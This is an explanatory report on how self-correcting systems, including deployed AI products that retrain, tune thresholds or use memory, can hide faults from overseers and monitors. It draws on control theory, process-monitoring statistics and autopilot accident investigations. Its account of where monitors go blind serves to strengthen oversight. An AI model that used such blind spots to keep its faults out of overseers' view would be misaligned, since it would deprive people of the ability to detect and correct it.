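# How online adaptation in deployed AI systems can hide faults from overseers

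## What online adaptation is and what overseers watch

Online adaptation is any change that a system makes to its weights, thresholds, memory or settings while in use, in response to the data it receives. Many AI products adapt in some way because conditions keep changing after testing, and adaptation keeps these products accurate. Here, a fault is a lasting departure of the system or its surroundings from what the design assumed, whether or not the output shows it. Adaptation can cancel the visible effect of a fault while the fault remains, so overseers lose the sign that would have prompted them to investigate.

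A home thermostat is a simple example. It switches the boiler on when the room falls below the set temperature and off when the room reaches it. Suppose a house loses 0.25 kilowatts of heat for every degree that it is warmer inside than outside, and its boiler delivers 10 kilowatts. At 20 °C indoors and 0 °C outdoors, the house loses 5 kilowatts, so the boiler runs half the time. It can keep the room at 20 °C until the outdoor temperature drops below −20 °C. Then scale builds up inside the boiler, and it delivers only 7 kilowatts. The thermostat now runs it 71% of the time, and the room stays at 20 °C. Nobody feels a difference until the outdoor temperature drops below −8 °C, when the house loses more than 7 kilowatts and the room cools even though the boiler runs constantly.

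Most people check the room temperature, which showed no sign of this fault. The fault showed up instead in the run time, the fuel bill and the lost reserve for cold nights. When a system corrects itself, what evidence of the fault is left, and where?

Real heating systems behave much like the invented one. Sawant and v. Bülow (2026), in *Prototype of a Commissioning-Friendly Fault Detection Tool for Residential Heat Pumps*, separate hard faults, such as a dead compressor, from soft faults, such as a fouled heat exchanger or a wrong controller setting. Soft faults can last whole heating seasons, and the studies they cite put the efficiency loss from undetected faults at up to 25%. Guo and Rasmussen (2021), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Residential HVAC Systems*, used thermostat records from nearly 370,000 American homes to look for the point where a system can no longer compensate,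 such as when an air conditioner runs continuously on a hot day and the room still climbs above its setting. Fault-free equipment of the right size seldom does this. Before that point, occupants may miss the problem for a long time. ACHR News (2014) reported a trial that year by EcoFactor in which 68% of occupants had not felt enough discomfort to recognise a problem, though EcoFactor was selling a monitoring service and had an interest in the figure.

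### The parts of a self-correcting system

A feedback loop measures a result, compares it with a target, makes a correction and measures again. The controller works out the correction, which is called the control action. In home heating, for example, the control action is how long the boiler runs. Parameters are the numbers inside a system that determine how it responds, such as the width of a thermostat's temperature band or the weights of a neural network. An ordinary thermostat changes its action but not its parameters, so it is a limiting case of adaptation. A fully adaptive system also changes its parameters or stored data, so a fault can be hidden in more places.

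A residual is the difference between an observed value and a model's prediction. When it is 0 °C outdoors, the scaled-up boiler runs 71% of the time. A model of the sound boiler predicts that this much running would heat the room to about 28.6 °C, but the thermometer reads 20 °C, so the residual is −8.6 degrees. Neither the room temperature nor the run time reveals the fault alone, because the temperature looks perfect and a sound boiler also runs 70% of the time when it is −8 °C outside. Sawant and v. Bülow use the same principle in their tool, which predicts the temperature of the water leaving a heat pump from its recent values, the outdoor temperature and whether the pump is on.

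Distribution shift is a change in the data a deployed model receives, compared with the data it was built on. It can happen without any component breaking. When a factory starts making a new kind of part, for example, a camera system built to inspect the old kind is not equipped to inspect the new one. That counts as a fault here because a design assumption no longer holds.

The monitor is the separate procedure, automatic or human, meant to raise an alarm, and overseers are the people who rely on it. Someone has to choose what the monitor reads. Veronica's *Automatically Detecting Faulty Regulation in HVAC Controls* describes a method from the US standards agency NIST that watches the temperatures and pressures being held steady, as well as the actuating variables, meaning the valves, dampers and similar parts that correct them.

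### Camouflaged failure

The classic statement of the problem comes from process plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge observed that sudden breakdowns are fairly easy to identify, but that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting changes in the variables, so that the trend becomes apparent only when it is beyond control. She concluded that the automatic equipment should also monitor the variables for unusual movement, and that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She thought graceful degradation, a gradual decline in performance, was a drawback in a supervised machine because it makes failure hard to monitor, although engineers counted it among the advantages of people over machines.

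She also didn't expect people to make up for this by watching harder. The vigilance studies she cited found that people can pay effective attention to a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. Monitoring therefore has to rely on alarms, and she asked who would notice when the alarm system was not working properly.

"Fail obviously" would be a dangerous rule if it meant that a machine must stop at the first sign of trouble. Bainbridge pointed out that some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, need stabilising and cannot simply shut down. Under a more workable interpretation, the machine can keep compensating as long as the compensation is clearly visible to overseers.

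An airliner accident two years later showed what happens when it is not. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, northwest of San Francisco, when its right outboard engine lost thrust. The imbalance pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it countered with the ailerons and spoilers, and the control wheel turned left. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). The wheel was at first 6 to 10 degrees to the left, and by the end it had reached 22.9 degrees. For much of that time the attitude indicator showed level wings or a very slight bank, and the heading changed by about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. The captain's attention was on the falling airspeed. Apart from airspeed, only the wheel showed that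 control was being lost, and the captain's regular scan did not include it.

Eventually the autopilot could no longer hold the aircraft level. The captain disconnected it 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the imbalance began, when the aircraft was already rolling to the right, and regained stable flight only at 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured. The NTSB found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Evidence of the trouble had been present in the cockpit throughout, and the NTSB put the main blame on the captain's failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause.

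### How deployed AI systems adapt in late 2026

Self-adjusting alert thresholds, where the monitor itself adapts, are probably the most ordinary form of adaptation. Azure Monitor, Microsoft's service for watching cloud software, can set thresholds from a metric's own history so that engineers don't have to choose them. Microsoft bases the thresholds on the last ten days of data and warns that slow changes "probably won't trigger an alert".

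A much simplified example shows why. Suppose an alarm sounds when an error rate differs by more than 1.5 percentage points from its average over the past ten days, and the error rate rises by 0.2 points a day. The average trails the current rate by five days' growth, or 1 point, so the alarm stays silent even after a hundred days, when the error rate is 20 points higher.

Sudden faults used to cause a different problem, because a long outage entered the history and could distort the limits well after it ended. Microsoft announced in August 2022 that the service now recognises prolonged outages and leaves them out of the training data (*Generally available*, 2022). This does not help with a slow decline, which has no distinct episode to leave out. Microsoft has since extended these thresholds to alerts based on log searches, in a public preview (Ben Porat, 2025).

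Periodic retraining is common as well. Engineers collect recent data, train a new version and replace the old one. GitHub has shipped several major updates of the model behind next edit suggestions, a feature of its coding assistant Copilot that predicts a programmer's next change. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) covers a new MVTec function that adapts deep learning models to changing production environments. Engineers, rather than the system itself, often make these changes, but retraining still belongs in this report when data from use drive it. The more of the work a pipeline automates, the less time people have to ask why the old version had stopped working.

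Memory changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The software stores notes, past cases or user preferences and adds them to the model's input in a later session. Chat assistants and agents commonly have some form of memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a memory system that lets agents with frozen weights learn from feedback in deployment, and tests it with Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats memory and weight updates as the two ways a language model can keep learning from its users.

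Developers rarely update a model's weights from live user feedback. The best documented case is Cursor, a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next action and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours in which the company releases a version, records which suggestions users accept and uses those records for the next step of reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025), by the developers of RLinf, calls this the first successful use of online reinforcement learning to improve a production service.

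Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after running it through a set of evaluations. In a comparison on live traffic, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often. Both measures are based on users' behaviour and are close to the signals that the training rewards. A later section discusses what can go wrong when training and oversight rely on the same feedback.

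In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself to the inputs it receives without being given correct answers. It is mostly a research technique, studied mainly in image classifiers. The heat pump tool of Sawant and v. Bülow uses a related but simpler method. An operator picks three days of sound operation to start from. Each day after that, the tool forecasts the water temperature, computes three measures of the residual and marks the day as faulty if any of them is too large. Otherwise, it adds the day to the training data and refits its model.

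The prototype missed no faults in eight of twelve real systems, with an average of 3.9 false alarm days per system. Keeping faulty days out of training is a sensible protection, but the tool excludes only the days it judges faulty. A fault that grows slowly enough to pass each day's test would gradually enter the baseline, much as the rising error rate did in the alert example.

#### How often the weights of leading language models change

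Providers usually update the best-known language models every few months, with a named release. Jackson and colleagues gave that figure for most providers when they called their own practice unusual. AIgazine, a secondary source, reported a faster schedule for xAI's Grok 4.20, with a weekly cycle of learning from user feedback.

Cost is one reason for the slow pace. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning (training that continues as new data arrive), Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) judge full retraining too expensive for frequent updates. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) emphasizes a different reason, the "loss of certification". Benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals refer to one exact set of weights, so after an update they describe a model that is no longer running. At Composer's fastest pace, that could happen four times in a day. Freezing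 the weights only partly solves this problem, because those reports do not cover what has since been added to the system's memory.

### Repair, compensation and concealment

When the watched signal returns to normal after an adaptation, three quite different things may have happened.

| Outcome | The fault | The result people care about | The watched signal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | gone | restored | normal | a model that has learned a new product |
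| Compensation | remains | kept up, at a cost | normal | a boiler that runs longer |
| Concealment | remains | still suffers | normal | an alert limit that rises with the error rate |

Most adaptation is meant to repair faults, and it can work well. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict maintenance needs at the engineering company Bosch, which introduced 25 product configurations over five years. A model trained only on older configurations is poorly matched to a new one, and learning from the new data corrects this. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives he tested, which included plain fine-tuning. The difficulty was learning new configurations without forgetting earlier ones still in operation. If a model did forget them and a dashboard tracked only the newest products,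 overseers would not see that the repair had caused a new fault.

Compensation maintains the result people want but causes losses elsewhere. Engineered Systems, a trade magazine, describes a building whose fans ran continuously and overcooled it, so the heating had to run all night. The building stayed comfortable, and its waste was "readily masked". Compensation also uses up reserve. The boiler's owner loses 12 degrees of protection against the cold, and the autopilot's remaining range of correction shrank as the wheel turned. Once the reserve is gone, a fault that has grown for months can look like a sudden failure.

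Concealment brings no such benefit, because users keep encountering the errors while the alarm's baseline shifts to include them. Both compensation and concealment are forms of absorption, in which adaptation cancels a fault's effect on the watched signal while the fault remains, but they call for different responses. An overseer may reasonably leave a compensating system running until a repair is possible, whereas a concealed fault is already harming users.

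An overseer cannot tell from the watched signal alone which of the three has occurred. They also need a fixed reference, meaning a model, dataset or test that is kept from adapting, to measure change against. This could be the rated output for the boiler, a labelled test set that includes the old products for a retrained model, and last year's limit for the alarm.

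## Feedback control moves a fault into the control action

The simplest self-correcting system to analyse is a controller whose settings never change. Even this controller can remove every lasting trace of a fault from the output by using integral control, which makes the correction proportional to the running total of past errors. An error is the difference between the output and its target. While the error keeps the same sign, the total keeps growing and so does the correction.

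Integral control is nearly universal in industry. The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulating controllers used the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) method. PID adds together terms for the present error, the accumulated past error (the integral term) and the error's rate of change. In a Chinese survey of power plant boilers and turbines, 98.1% of controllers included the integral term.

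### Why the error disappears

Suppose that a process responds to each correction one step later. Let e(t) be the error at step t, x(t) the control action chosen at that step, and d(t) the disturbance, meaning everything that pushes the output off target, including faults. Then:

e(t+1) = x(t) + d(t+1)

x(t) = −k × [e(0) + e(1) + … + e(t)]

The gain, k, sets how strongly the controller reacts. Each new error changes the control action by −k × e(t). If a fault adds a constant amount to the disturbance and nothing else changes, the next error equals the current one plus that change:

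e(t+1) = e(t) − k × e(t) = (1 − k) × e(t)

The error therefore shrinks by the same factor at every step, provided that k is between 0 and 2.

With a fault of size 1 and a gain of 0.3, the errors are 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.34, 0.24, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.08, so the error is below 0.1 after seven steps. Meanwhile, the control action goes from −0.3 to −0.51 to −0.66, approaches −1 and stays there. The fault still pushes the output up by 1, but the controller now cancels this by pushing it down by the same amount. Real outputs also contain random noise, but the average error follows the same sequence.

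Åström and Murray give a more general proof. Suppose the system settled with a constant nonzero error. The running total of the error would grow without limit, and so would the control action, which contradicts the supposition. So if the system settles, the error is zero. The proof holds even if the process is nonlinear or changes over time. A purely proportional controller, which reacts only to the present error, does not guarantee this. In one of the book's examples, the target changes by 1 and proportional control leaves a permanent error of 0.5 at a gain of 1, and 0.17 at a gain of 5.

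The proof assumes that the system can settle, which requires the control action to have enough range. If the control action in the example could go no lower than −0.8, a fault of size 1 would leave a permanent error of 0.2. A fault that keeps growing also prevents the error from reaching zero, but the remaining error can be tiny. If the fault grows by 0.01 per step, the error levels off at 0.01 divided by the gain, or 0.033. By the time the control action reaches its limit of −0.8, the fault has been growing for more than 80 steps and the output has barely moved. From then on, the error grows by 0.01 per step, as if the fault had just begun.

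### The window of opportunity

Factories commonly monitor quality with a Shewhart chart, which plots each measurement and raises an alarm when one falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations on either side of the target. If a fault shifts the output permanently, every new measurement is another chance to catch it. Under integral control, the shift fades, so the chart can catch the fault only during the transient, the short period before the correction takes full effect. Tsung (2001), in *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes*, calls this a limited "window of opportunity".

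The window for detecting the fault can be very narrow. Suppose the fault is twice the standard deviation of the output noise, and the noise is independent between measurements. Without control, each measurement has a 15.9% chance of crossing the limit, so the alarm sounds after about six measurements on average. With a control gain of 0.3, that chance is 15.9% for the first measurement, 5.5% for the second and 2.2% for the third. The chart has only a 24% chance of catching the fault in the first seven measurements. After that, the chance per measurement falls back towards 0.27%, the false-alarm rate of a healthy process.

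Better control shortens the window further. For a fault of size 1, the errors in the example add up to 1/k, so a higher gain k reduces the total error. The error takes 22 steps to fall below 0.1 with a gain of 0.1, but three steps with a gain of 0.6. Åström and Murray treat the total error as a measure of how well a controller rejects disturbances. An engineer who tunes a controller to reduce it also reduces the evidence available to an alarm that monitors the output.

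### Where the missing variation goes

Tsung showed that, under certain conditions, the variation that control removes from the output reappears in full in the control action. He modelled the disturbance with a standard time series formula, in which a(t) is a random shock that nobody can predict:

d(t) = φ × d(t−1) + a(t) − θ × a(t−1)

The number φ sets how strongly each disturbance depends on the one before, and θ sets how much of the previous shock is subtracted. The disturbance drifts slowly when φ is large and positive, and tends to change sign at each step when φ is negative.

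The best controller for this process forecasts the next disturbance and applies the opposite correction. Whatever it fails to forecast remains in the output as error. Each disturbance is therefore the sum of a forecast and a forecast error. The best possible forecast is uncorrelated with its own error, so the variances add up:

variance of the disturbance = variance of the control action + variance of the output

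For example, with φ = 0.8, θ = −0.5 and a shock variance of 1, the disturbance has a variance of 5.69. Control reduces the output's variance to 1, and the other 4.69 appears in the control action. An overseer who sees only the output misses 82% of the variation. The two variances add up exactly only if the controller forecasts this well and the process responds fully within one step, but integral control also moves a fault from the output into the control action.

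The chemical engineer J. F. MacGregor had already suggested monitoring the control action in 1991, because a fault would call for larger corrections than usual. Since successive control actions are correlated, some later researchers subtracted a forecast from each one and charted the remainder. Tsung found that this chart misses the same faults as a chart of the output. The best forecast of the next control action is φ times the current one, and subtracting it leaves the output error multiplied by a constant. The fault shows up in the level of the control action, so he recommends charting that level directly, with limits that allow for the correlation.

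### Which signal gives the alarm first

Tsung compared the two charts by their average run length, the average number of observations before a chart raises an alarm. A good chart has a long average run length when nothing is wrong and a short one after a fault. He set the limits so that both charts gave a false alarm about once every 370 observations. He then introduced a lasting fault twice as large as the standard deviation of the disturbance and simulated each of four processes 10,000 times.

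| Case | φ | θ | Share of the fault left in the output | Average run length, control action | Average run length, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | 7.6 | 40.9 |
| (b) | 0.8 | −0.5 | 13% | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| (c) | −0.8 | 0.5 | 360% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| (d) | −0.8 | −0.5 | 120% | 56.2 | 2.9 |

Tsung's equations imply that the share left in the output is (1 − φ)/(1 − θ) once the transient is over. Some remains because this controller gradually discounts past errors instead of adding them all up. As φ approaches 1, the controller becomes an integral controller and the share falls to zero.

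In case (a), the controller cancels 60% of the fault. What remains is small compared with the noise in the output, so the output chart is slow to detect it. The control action normally varies little, so the correction stands out there, and a chart of the control action raises the alarm more than five times sooner.

The order reverses in case (d), where the fault is plain in the output but the control action shifts too little to attract attention. The controller suits disturbances that tend to switch direction, so a steady fault leads it to push the output 20% further off target than it would have been without control.

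Case (c) is an extreme version of the same mismatch. The controller more than triples the fault's effect, and both charts raise the alarm almost at once.

In case (b), the output chart's average delay is misleading because it combines mostly short delays with a few very long ones. Tsung's equations imply that the first observation after the fault has about a 96% chance of triggering the output alarm. If it doesn't, the chart needs roughly another hundred observations on average, because only 13% of the fault remains in the output. In the single run that Tsung plotted, the output chart raised no alarm in 50 observations, whereas the control action chart raised one at the 16th. An overseer who cares most about avoiding very long delays might prefer the control action chart here, despite its higher average delay.

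Which signal works better depends on the disturbance and on how the controller responds to it. Tsung notes that φ is often larger than θ in practice. This is true only of cases (a) and (b), so the poor result for the control action in case (d) may be less common than the table suggests.

### Watching both signals together

Engineers rarely know a process well enough to choose between the two signals in advance, so Tsung recommends monitoring both, which is called joint monitoring. The obvious method is to run a chart for each signal and respond to an alarm on either, but two charts give more false alarms than one. A Bonferroni correction compensates by giving each chart half of the permitted false alarm rate. To keep the overall rate at 0.27%, each chart's limits must widen from 3 to about 3.2 standard deviations, which makes both charts a little slower to catch a real fault.

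This method ignores how the output and the control action normally move together. Hotelling's T² statistic accounts for this by measuring how far the pair of values lies from normal, relative to their usual spread and correlation. It can therefore flag a combination that a healthy system almost never produces, even when each value is within its own limits. In earlier work, Tsung and two colleagues found that Hotelling's method may do better when the two signals are strongly correlated, and Bonferroni's when they are not. Hotelling's method also requires a good estimate of the correlation, and with a bad estimate it can perform worse than the simpler charts.

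A less demanding option is to chart one weighted sum of the two signals. The right weights can change over time, so Tsung proposed updating them as new data arrive. This makes the monitor adaptive too, so a slow fault could enter its baseline, as it can with self-adjusting alert thresholds.

Combining the signals also makes an alarm harder to interpret. Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2020) point out in *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control* that separate charts may better show how a disturbance and the controller's performance affect the process. For example, if the output is on target but the control action has moved to a new level, the controller is probably compensating for something.

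### Telling a fault from an ordinary disturbance

An unusual control action does not prove there is a fault, since even a boiler with no faults runs longer in cold weather. The overseer needs to know what the controller is compensating for and whether it needs fixing.

In 1988, MacGregor described automatic control strategies as "bandaids that hide things that should be improved at the process level". Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues quote this remark in *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (1992) but argue for using both compensation and repair, because some causes of variation, such as differences between batches of crude oil, are often not feasible to remove. They recommend that the controller compensate for predictable variation while a separate monitor checks for unexpected causes that people can remove.

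They tried this approach at a General Electric plant that made a polymer resin in batches. The amount of catalyst, normally 50 gallons, was adjusted to keep the resin's viscosity at 100 units, with both quantities on coded scales. The team estimated how much each extra gallon raised the viscosity, which let them work out what each batch would have measured if the catalyst had stayed at 50 gallons. For one reactor, this reconstructed viscosity dropped sharply from the 84th batch onwards.

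The accuracy of the reconstruction depends on the estimate of how much each gallon adds. The plant's rule of thumb was 0.75 units per gallon. The first data set gave an estimate of 1.09, and the team settled on 1.5 after analysing more data. If a reactor needed four extra gallons to stay on target, the hidden drop would be 3 units by the rule of thumb and 6 units by the team's final figure.

*Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops* (Sconyers, Lee and colleagues, 2013) shows this masking in a simulation. A small autonomous hovercraft with two thrust fans steered through five target points while the researchers recorded its motor commands. They then replayed those commands without feedback while the left fan produced 20% less thrust. The hovercraft missed its targets, and the problem was obvious after the second one. With feedback back on, it reached all five points despite the same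 fault. The controller also included a neural network that adapted to errors in the model, so some of the compensation may have been in the network's parameters, which the next section covers.

Sconyers and colleagues looked for the fault using signals from inside the control loop. They modelled it as rising electrical resistance in the left motor, which they could estimate from the voltage applied to the motor and the resulting current. They also compared the thrust commands with how fast the hovercraft turned. A particle filter combined the two measures. It keeps many possible values for the size of the fault, gives more weight to those that fit the latest measurements, and raises an alarm when the estimate is clearly different from a healthy baseline.

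The full method detected the growing fault in simulation. On the real hovercraft, the team tested only the turning measure, with three runs at each of four levels of thrust loss: 0%, 30%, 50% and 70%. Averaging over more samples made the measure steadier but slower. The hardware tests did not include a 20% loss, which feedback had masked in the simulation. They also covered only one type of fault, chosen in advance. The team left a full experimental study of how to separate faults from disturbances for later work.

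The more recent *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) looked for damage without modelling a particular fault. The researchers trimmed the propeller blades of a small four-rotor drone and flew it 247 times with 0%, 10% or 15% damage. With 10% damage, the drone flew nearly the same path as when it was undamaged. With 15%, it occasionally went out of control in demanding conditions, and at about 30% it did so consistently.

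Van Beers and colleagues measured how closely each rotor's speed resembled its own speed one sample earlier. Systems near instability recover more slowly from small disturbances, so successive values become more alike. The measure was higher in damaged drones, but at 10% damage the difference was small. A randomly chosen value from a damaged drone exceeded one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At 15% damage, the figure was 76%. The early signal is therefore detectable across many flights but is weak evidence about any single flight. They add that the measure does not show the cause or how close the drone is to losing control, and that it requires a record of normal behaviour for comparison.

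### An autopilot and a thin layer of ice

On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 twin-engine turboprop with 29 people aboard, was descending towards Detroit on autopilot. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) concluded that a thin, rough layer of ice had probably built up on the wings as the aircraft descended from 7,000 to 4,000 feet. The pilots may have been unable to perceive it. Over four and a half to five minutes, the ice gradually degraded the aircraft's performance, while the autopilot flew turns, descents and speed reductions that made the change hard to notice.

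Air traffic control then asked for a left turn and a speed of 150 knots. As the aircraft slowed through about 155 knots, the left bank steepened past 20 degrees, faster than the autopilot's design called for. The autopilot responded by turning the control wheel right, which moved the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft. For the next 14 seconds, the wheel moved further right while the aircraft rolled further left. When the bank passed 45 degrees, the autopilot reached its limit and disconnected. In less than two seconds, the wheel swung from 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left and the aircraft rolled to about 140 degrees, almost upside down. Everyone aboard died.

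The autopilot's correction may even have added to the problem. Wind tunnel research and computer studies indicated that lowering an aileron on an iced wing can disrupt the airflow and reduce lift on that side. This would have weakened the correction or possibly reversed its effect. In that case, the aircraft would have had less control left than the remaining wheel travel suggested.

As in the China Airlines 747, the pilots had evidence in the cockpit that something was wrong, because the control wheel was turned right during a left turn. But the wheel moved no more than 10 degrees, and the bank stayed within 30 degrees, until about eight seconds before the upset, when the pilots were dealing with the low airspeed. The stall warning activated only after the autopilot had disconnected. The NTSB concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the extra force needed on the wheel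 and changed their speed or otherwise avoided the loss of control. Simulator tests suggested that, until the autopilot disconnected, the pilots could have prevented the loss of control by reducing the angle at which the wings met the air.

Masking was only part of the cause. The NTSB mainly blamed the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for inadequate icing certification standards, for not ensuring that airlines adopted an approved de-icing procedure, and for not requiring adequate minimum speeds in icing. It found that the crew's decision to fly near the lower end of the speed range with the flaps retracted contributed, as did Comair's unclear guidance on minimum speeds.

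Comair's manuals had warned since the summer of 1996 that the autopilot "may mask cues that indicate adverse changes in handling characteristics". They prohibited using the autopilot in one severe form of icing, caused by unusually large supercooled droplets. The prohibition depended on pilots recognising the ice, and the crew of flight 3272 probably saw little or none. The NTSB therefore recommended that turboprop crews disengage the autopilot whenever they switch on the anti-ice systems, whether or not they can see ice. It also called for a warning as soon as the bank exceeds the autopilot's normal maximum command, about 25 degrees on this aircraft. The bank passed 30 degrees about eight seconds before the upset, so such a warning would have given the crew at least about that long to react.

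## Self-tuning moves a fault into the parameters

When a controller has fixed settings, a fault shows up in its control actions, where a separate chart may detect it. A self-tuning controller also keeps revising its model of the process, so the fault can end up in the model's parameters. The controller repeatedly estimates these parameters from incoming data, then computes the correction that would be best if the estimates were exactly right, a step called certainty equivalence. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) points out that such a controller estimates parameters without accounting for how its corrections shape the data, and chooses corrections without accounting for how uncertain the estimates are.

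This works well when the model has the right form and only its numbers are unknown. Trouble starts when the model leaves something out.

### A fault that turns into a wrong estimate

Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, reduces the problem to a process with one output y(t), one control action u(t) and a constant push a:

y(t+1) = 1.5 × y(t) + a + u(t)

Without control this process is unstable, because each output is at least 1.5 times the one before. The controller's model has no term for the push, only one unknown number m:

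y(t+1) = m × y(t) + u(t)

The target is 1, so the controller chooses the action that would bring the next output to 1 if the model were right:

u(t) = 1 − m(t) × y(t)

The model's prediction is therefore always 1, and the residual is always the distance between the output and the target. After each step, the estimator moves m in proportion to that residual:

m(t+1) = m(t) + γ × y(t) × [y(t+1) − 1] / [α + y(t)²]

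The step size γ sets how fast m changes, and α stops the correction from becoming too large when the output is near zero. Åström sets both to 0.1.

Suppose the process starts healthy, with a = 0, m = 1.5 and the output at 1. Then a fault adds a constant push of a = 0.9, and the next output is 1.9. If m were frozen at 1.5, the output would stay at 1.9 and the fault would be easy to see. With adaptation, the output falls to 1.40 after ten steps and 1.21 after twenty, while m climbs to 1.88 and then 2.08. Both settle when the residual is zero, which requires the estimate m to equal 1.5 + a, or 2.4. The output is then exactly 1.

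A monitor that compares the output with the current model now finds perfect agreement. Checking the control action against the model doesn't reveal the fault either, because the action has moved from −0.5 to −1.4, which is exactly the correct action under the revised model. The change can be detected only by comparison with a fixed reference, such as the original value of 1.5.

Integral control would also have brought the output back to 1, but self-tuning does so by changing m, which determines how strongly the controller reacts to other disturbances too. With m at 1.5, a brief disturbance disappears after one step. With m held at 2.4, each deviation comes back with the opposite sign and 90% of its size, so a disturbance of 1 takes 22 steps to fall below 0.1. The fault has removed most of the loop's stability margin, though the average output still looks correct.

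### The limit at which bursts begin

A slightly larger fault removes the rest. To find the limit, let p be a small deviation of the output from 1 and q a small deviation of the estimate from its resting value of 1.5 + a. Dropping products of small numbers, the equations become:

p(t+1) = −a × p(t) − q(t)

q(t+1) = −g × a × p(t) + (1 − g) × q(t)

where g = γ/(α + 1), or 0.0909 with Åström's settings. At the limit, a deviation flips its sign at every step without growing or shrinking, so p(t+1) = −p(t) and q(t+1) = −q(t). The first equation then gives q = (1 − a) × p. Putting this into the second gives g × a = (2 − g) × (1 − a), which simplifies to:

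a = 1 − g/2 = 0.955

Small deviations die out below this value and grow above it. The fault of 0.9 was only 6% below the limit. If the estimate stayed frozen at its resting value, the loop would remain stable until a reached 1, so adaptation lowers the limit from 1 to 0.955.

The limit also depends on the target. With a target of 0.5, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.48, because a lower output requires a larger error in m to cancel the same push.

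Once the resting point is unstable, Åström's simulations show bursting, a sudden, temporary instability after a long quiet period. *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems* (España and Praly, 1993) traces the cycle in nearly the same system. During the quiet period, m creeps upwards. When it passes 2.5, each swing in the output is larger than the one before. The swings soon dwarf the constant push, so the data once again fit a value near 1.5, and m drops back. The output settles, the push regains its influence and m starts to creep up again.

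España and Praly found that the outcome depends on the ratio of the target to the disturbance. When adaptation is slow and the ratio is above 1, the output settles on target. For ratios between 0 and 1, they conjecture that any bursts gradually fade and the output ends up alternating between two values. If the disturbance opposes the target and is larger, bursts can continue indefinitely, and from some starting points the estimate grows without limit. Regulators are ordinarily used to hold a quantity near zero, where the target and the disturbances are both small, so a slight change in either can move the system from one of these regimes to another. España and Praly therefore call this a critical working condition.

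### When the data reveal only a ratio

The model in Åström's example had the wrong form, but a model with the right form can also go wrong if the data contain too little information about it. España and Praly credit Anderson with first showing, in 1985, that disturbances can set off abrupt, explosive transients in adaptive systems. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) considers several widely known estimation algorithms and links these bursts to input that varies too little.

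A process with two unknown numbers illustrates the mechanism. It loses a share c of its output at each step, and each unit of control action adds b:

y(t+1) = y(t) − c × y(t) + b × u(t)

Suppose the true values are b = 1 and c = 0.5. Under a constant input of 1, the output settles at b/c, or 2. The estimates b = 0.8 and c = 0.4 predict the same output, as do b = 0.4 and c = 0.2. Data from steady operation determine only the ratio b/c, so the two parameters are not separately identifiable.

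Small disturbances keep shifting both estimates. The data correct shifts that change the ratio, but not those that scale both estimates by the same factor. The estimates can therefore move slowly along the line of constant ratio, which engineers call parameter drift, while the output stays on target and the residual stays near zero.

The drift matters because the controller divides by its estimate of b when it works out how hard to push. Suppose that both estimates have shrunk to a fraction f of their true values. Then the output error e follows the rule:

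e(t+1) = (1 − 1/f) × e(t)

With correct estimates, f is 1 and an error disappears in one step. At f = 0.8, each step leaves a quarter of the error, with the opposite sign. At f = 0.5, the error changes sign at every step without shrinking. At f = 0.4, it grows by half at every step, so an error of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 12 steps.

That explosion corrects the estimates, because the output and the control action now swing widely and each new pair of values gives another equation for b and c. The estimates return to about 1 and 0.5, and the loop settles. The data then become uninformative again, and the drift resumes. An overseer who looks only at the output sees long periods of excellent control with an occasional unexplained upset.

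The same gap can hide a real fault. If b and c both doubled, for example because of a stronger actuator and a worse leak, the steady output would still be 2. The estimates would not change, but the controller would suddenly be at f = 0.5, on the edge of instability.

### How much variation is enough

The cure for an unidentifiable parameter is input that varies enough, for long enough. Engineers call this persistent excitation and define it exactly. Let w(t) be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, which is u(t) and −y(t) in the example. The signals are persistently exciting if there is a window of T steps and a number δ above zero such that, for every starting time and every direction v of length 1:

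the sum of (v · w(t))² over the next T steps is at least δ

A direction v is a combination of errors in the parameters, and v · w(t) is its effect on the predicted output. Under the condition, no combination of errors can stay invisible for longer than T steps. At the steady point in the example, w is always (1, −2). If the error in b is twice the error in c, their effects cancel at every step (1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0), so the condition fails however long the window is.

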